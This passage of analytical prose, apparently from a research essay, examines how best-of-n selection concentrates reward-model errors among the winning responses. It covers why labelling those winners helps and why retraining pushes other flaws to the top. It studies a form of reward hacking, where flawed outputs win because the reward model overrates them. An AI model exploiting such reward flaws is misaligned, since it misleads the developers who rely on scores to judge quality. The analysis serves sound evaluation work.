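This shows that labels on high-scoring responses are especially useful, but both explanations predict it. High-scoring wrong solutions are rare in random samples, so labelling them fills a gap. They are also, by definition, the reward model's worst mistakes, and correcting those should improve best-of-n whatever caused them. A test could separate the explanations by adding the same number of labels to two kinds of response that the reward model overrates equally, one rare in its training data and one common. If scarcity is the cause, the error on the rare kind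 should shrink quickly. The error on the common kind should change little, because it has persisted despite many labels.

Retraining also changes the scores, and so changes which responses win. The new winners are as concentrated at the top of the new ranking as the old winners were at the top of the old one, because the same density formula applies to any reward model. Suppose a language model has ten different flaws, each in one response per thousand, and the reward model scores all ten above every sound response. At n = 1,000, nearly every winner is flawed. Among 100 labelled winners, about 63 have the highest-scoring flaw, 23 the next and 9 the one after that, while the five lowest-scoring flaws hardly appear.

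If retraining completely corrects the five highest-scoring flaws, more than 99% of the new winners are still flawed, because outputs with the other five flaws now win. Another round of labelling would reveal most of those flaws. Developers can make progress by repeating this process, provided that the number of serious flaws is limited and that correcting one doesn't create another. They need to judge each round on fresh winners chosen by the retrained reward model. Almost all the flaws found in the old winners are among the five already corrected, so the retrained model would appear to have solved the problem if it were tested on those.
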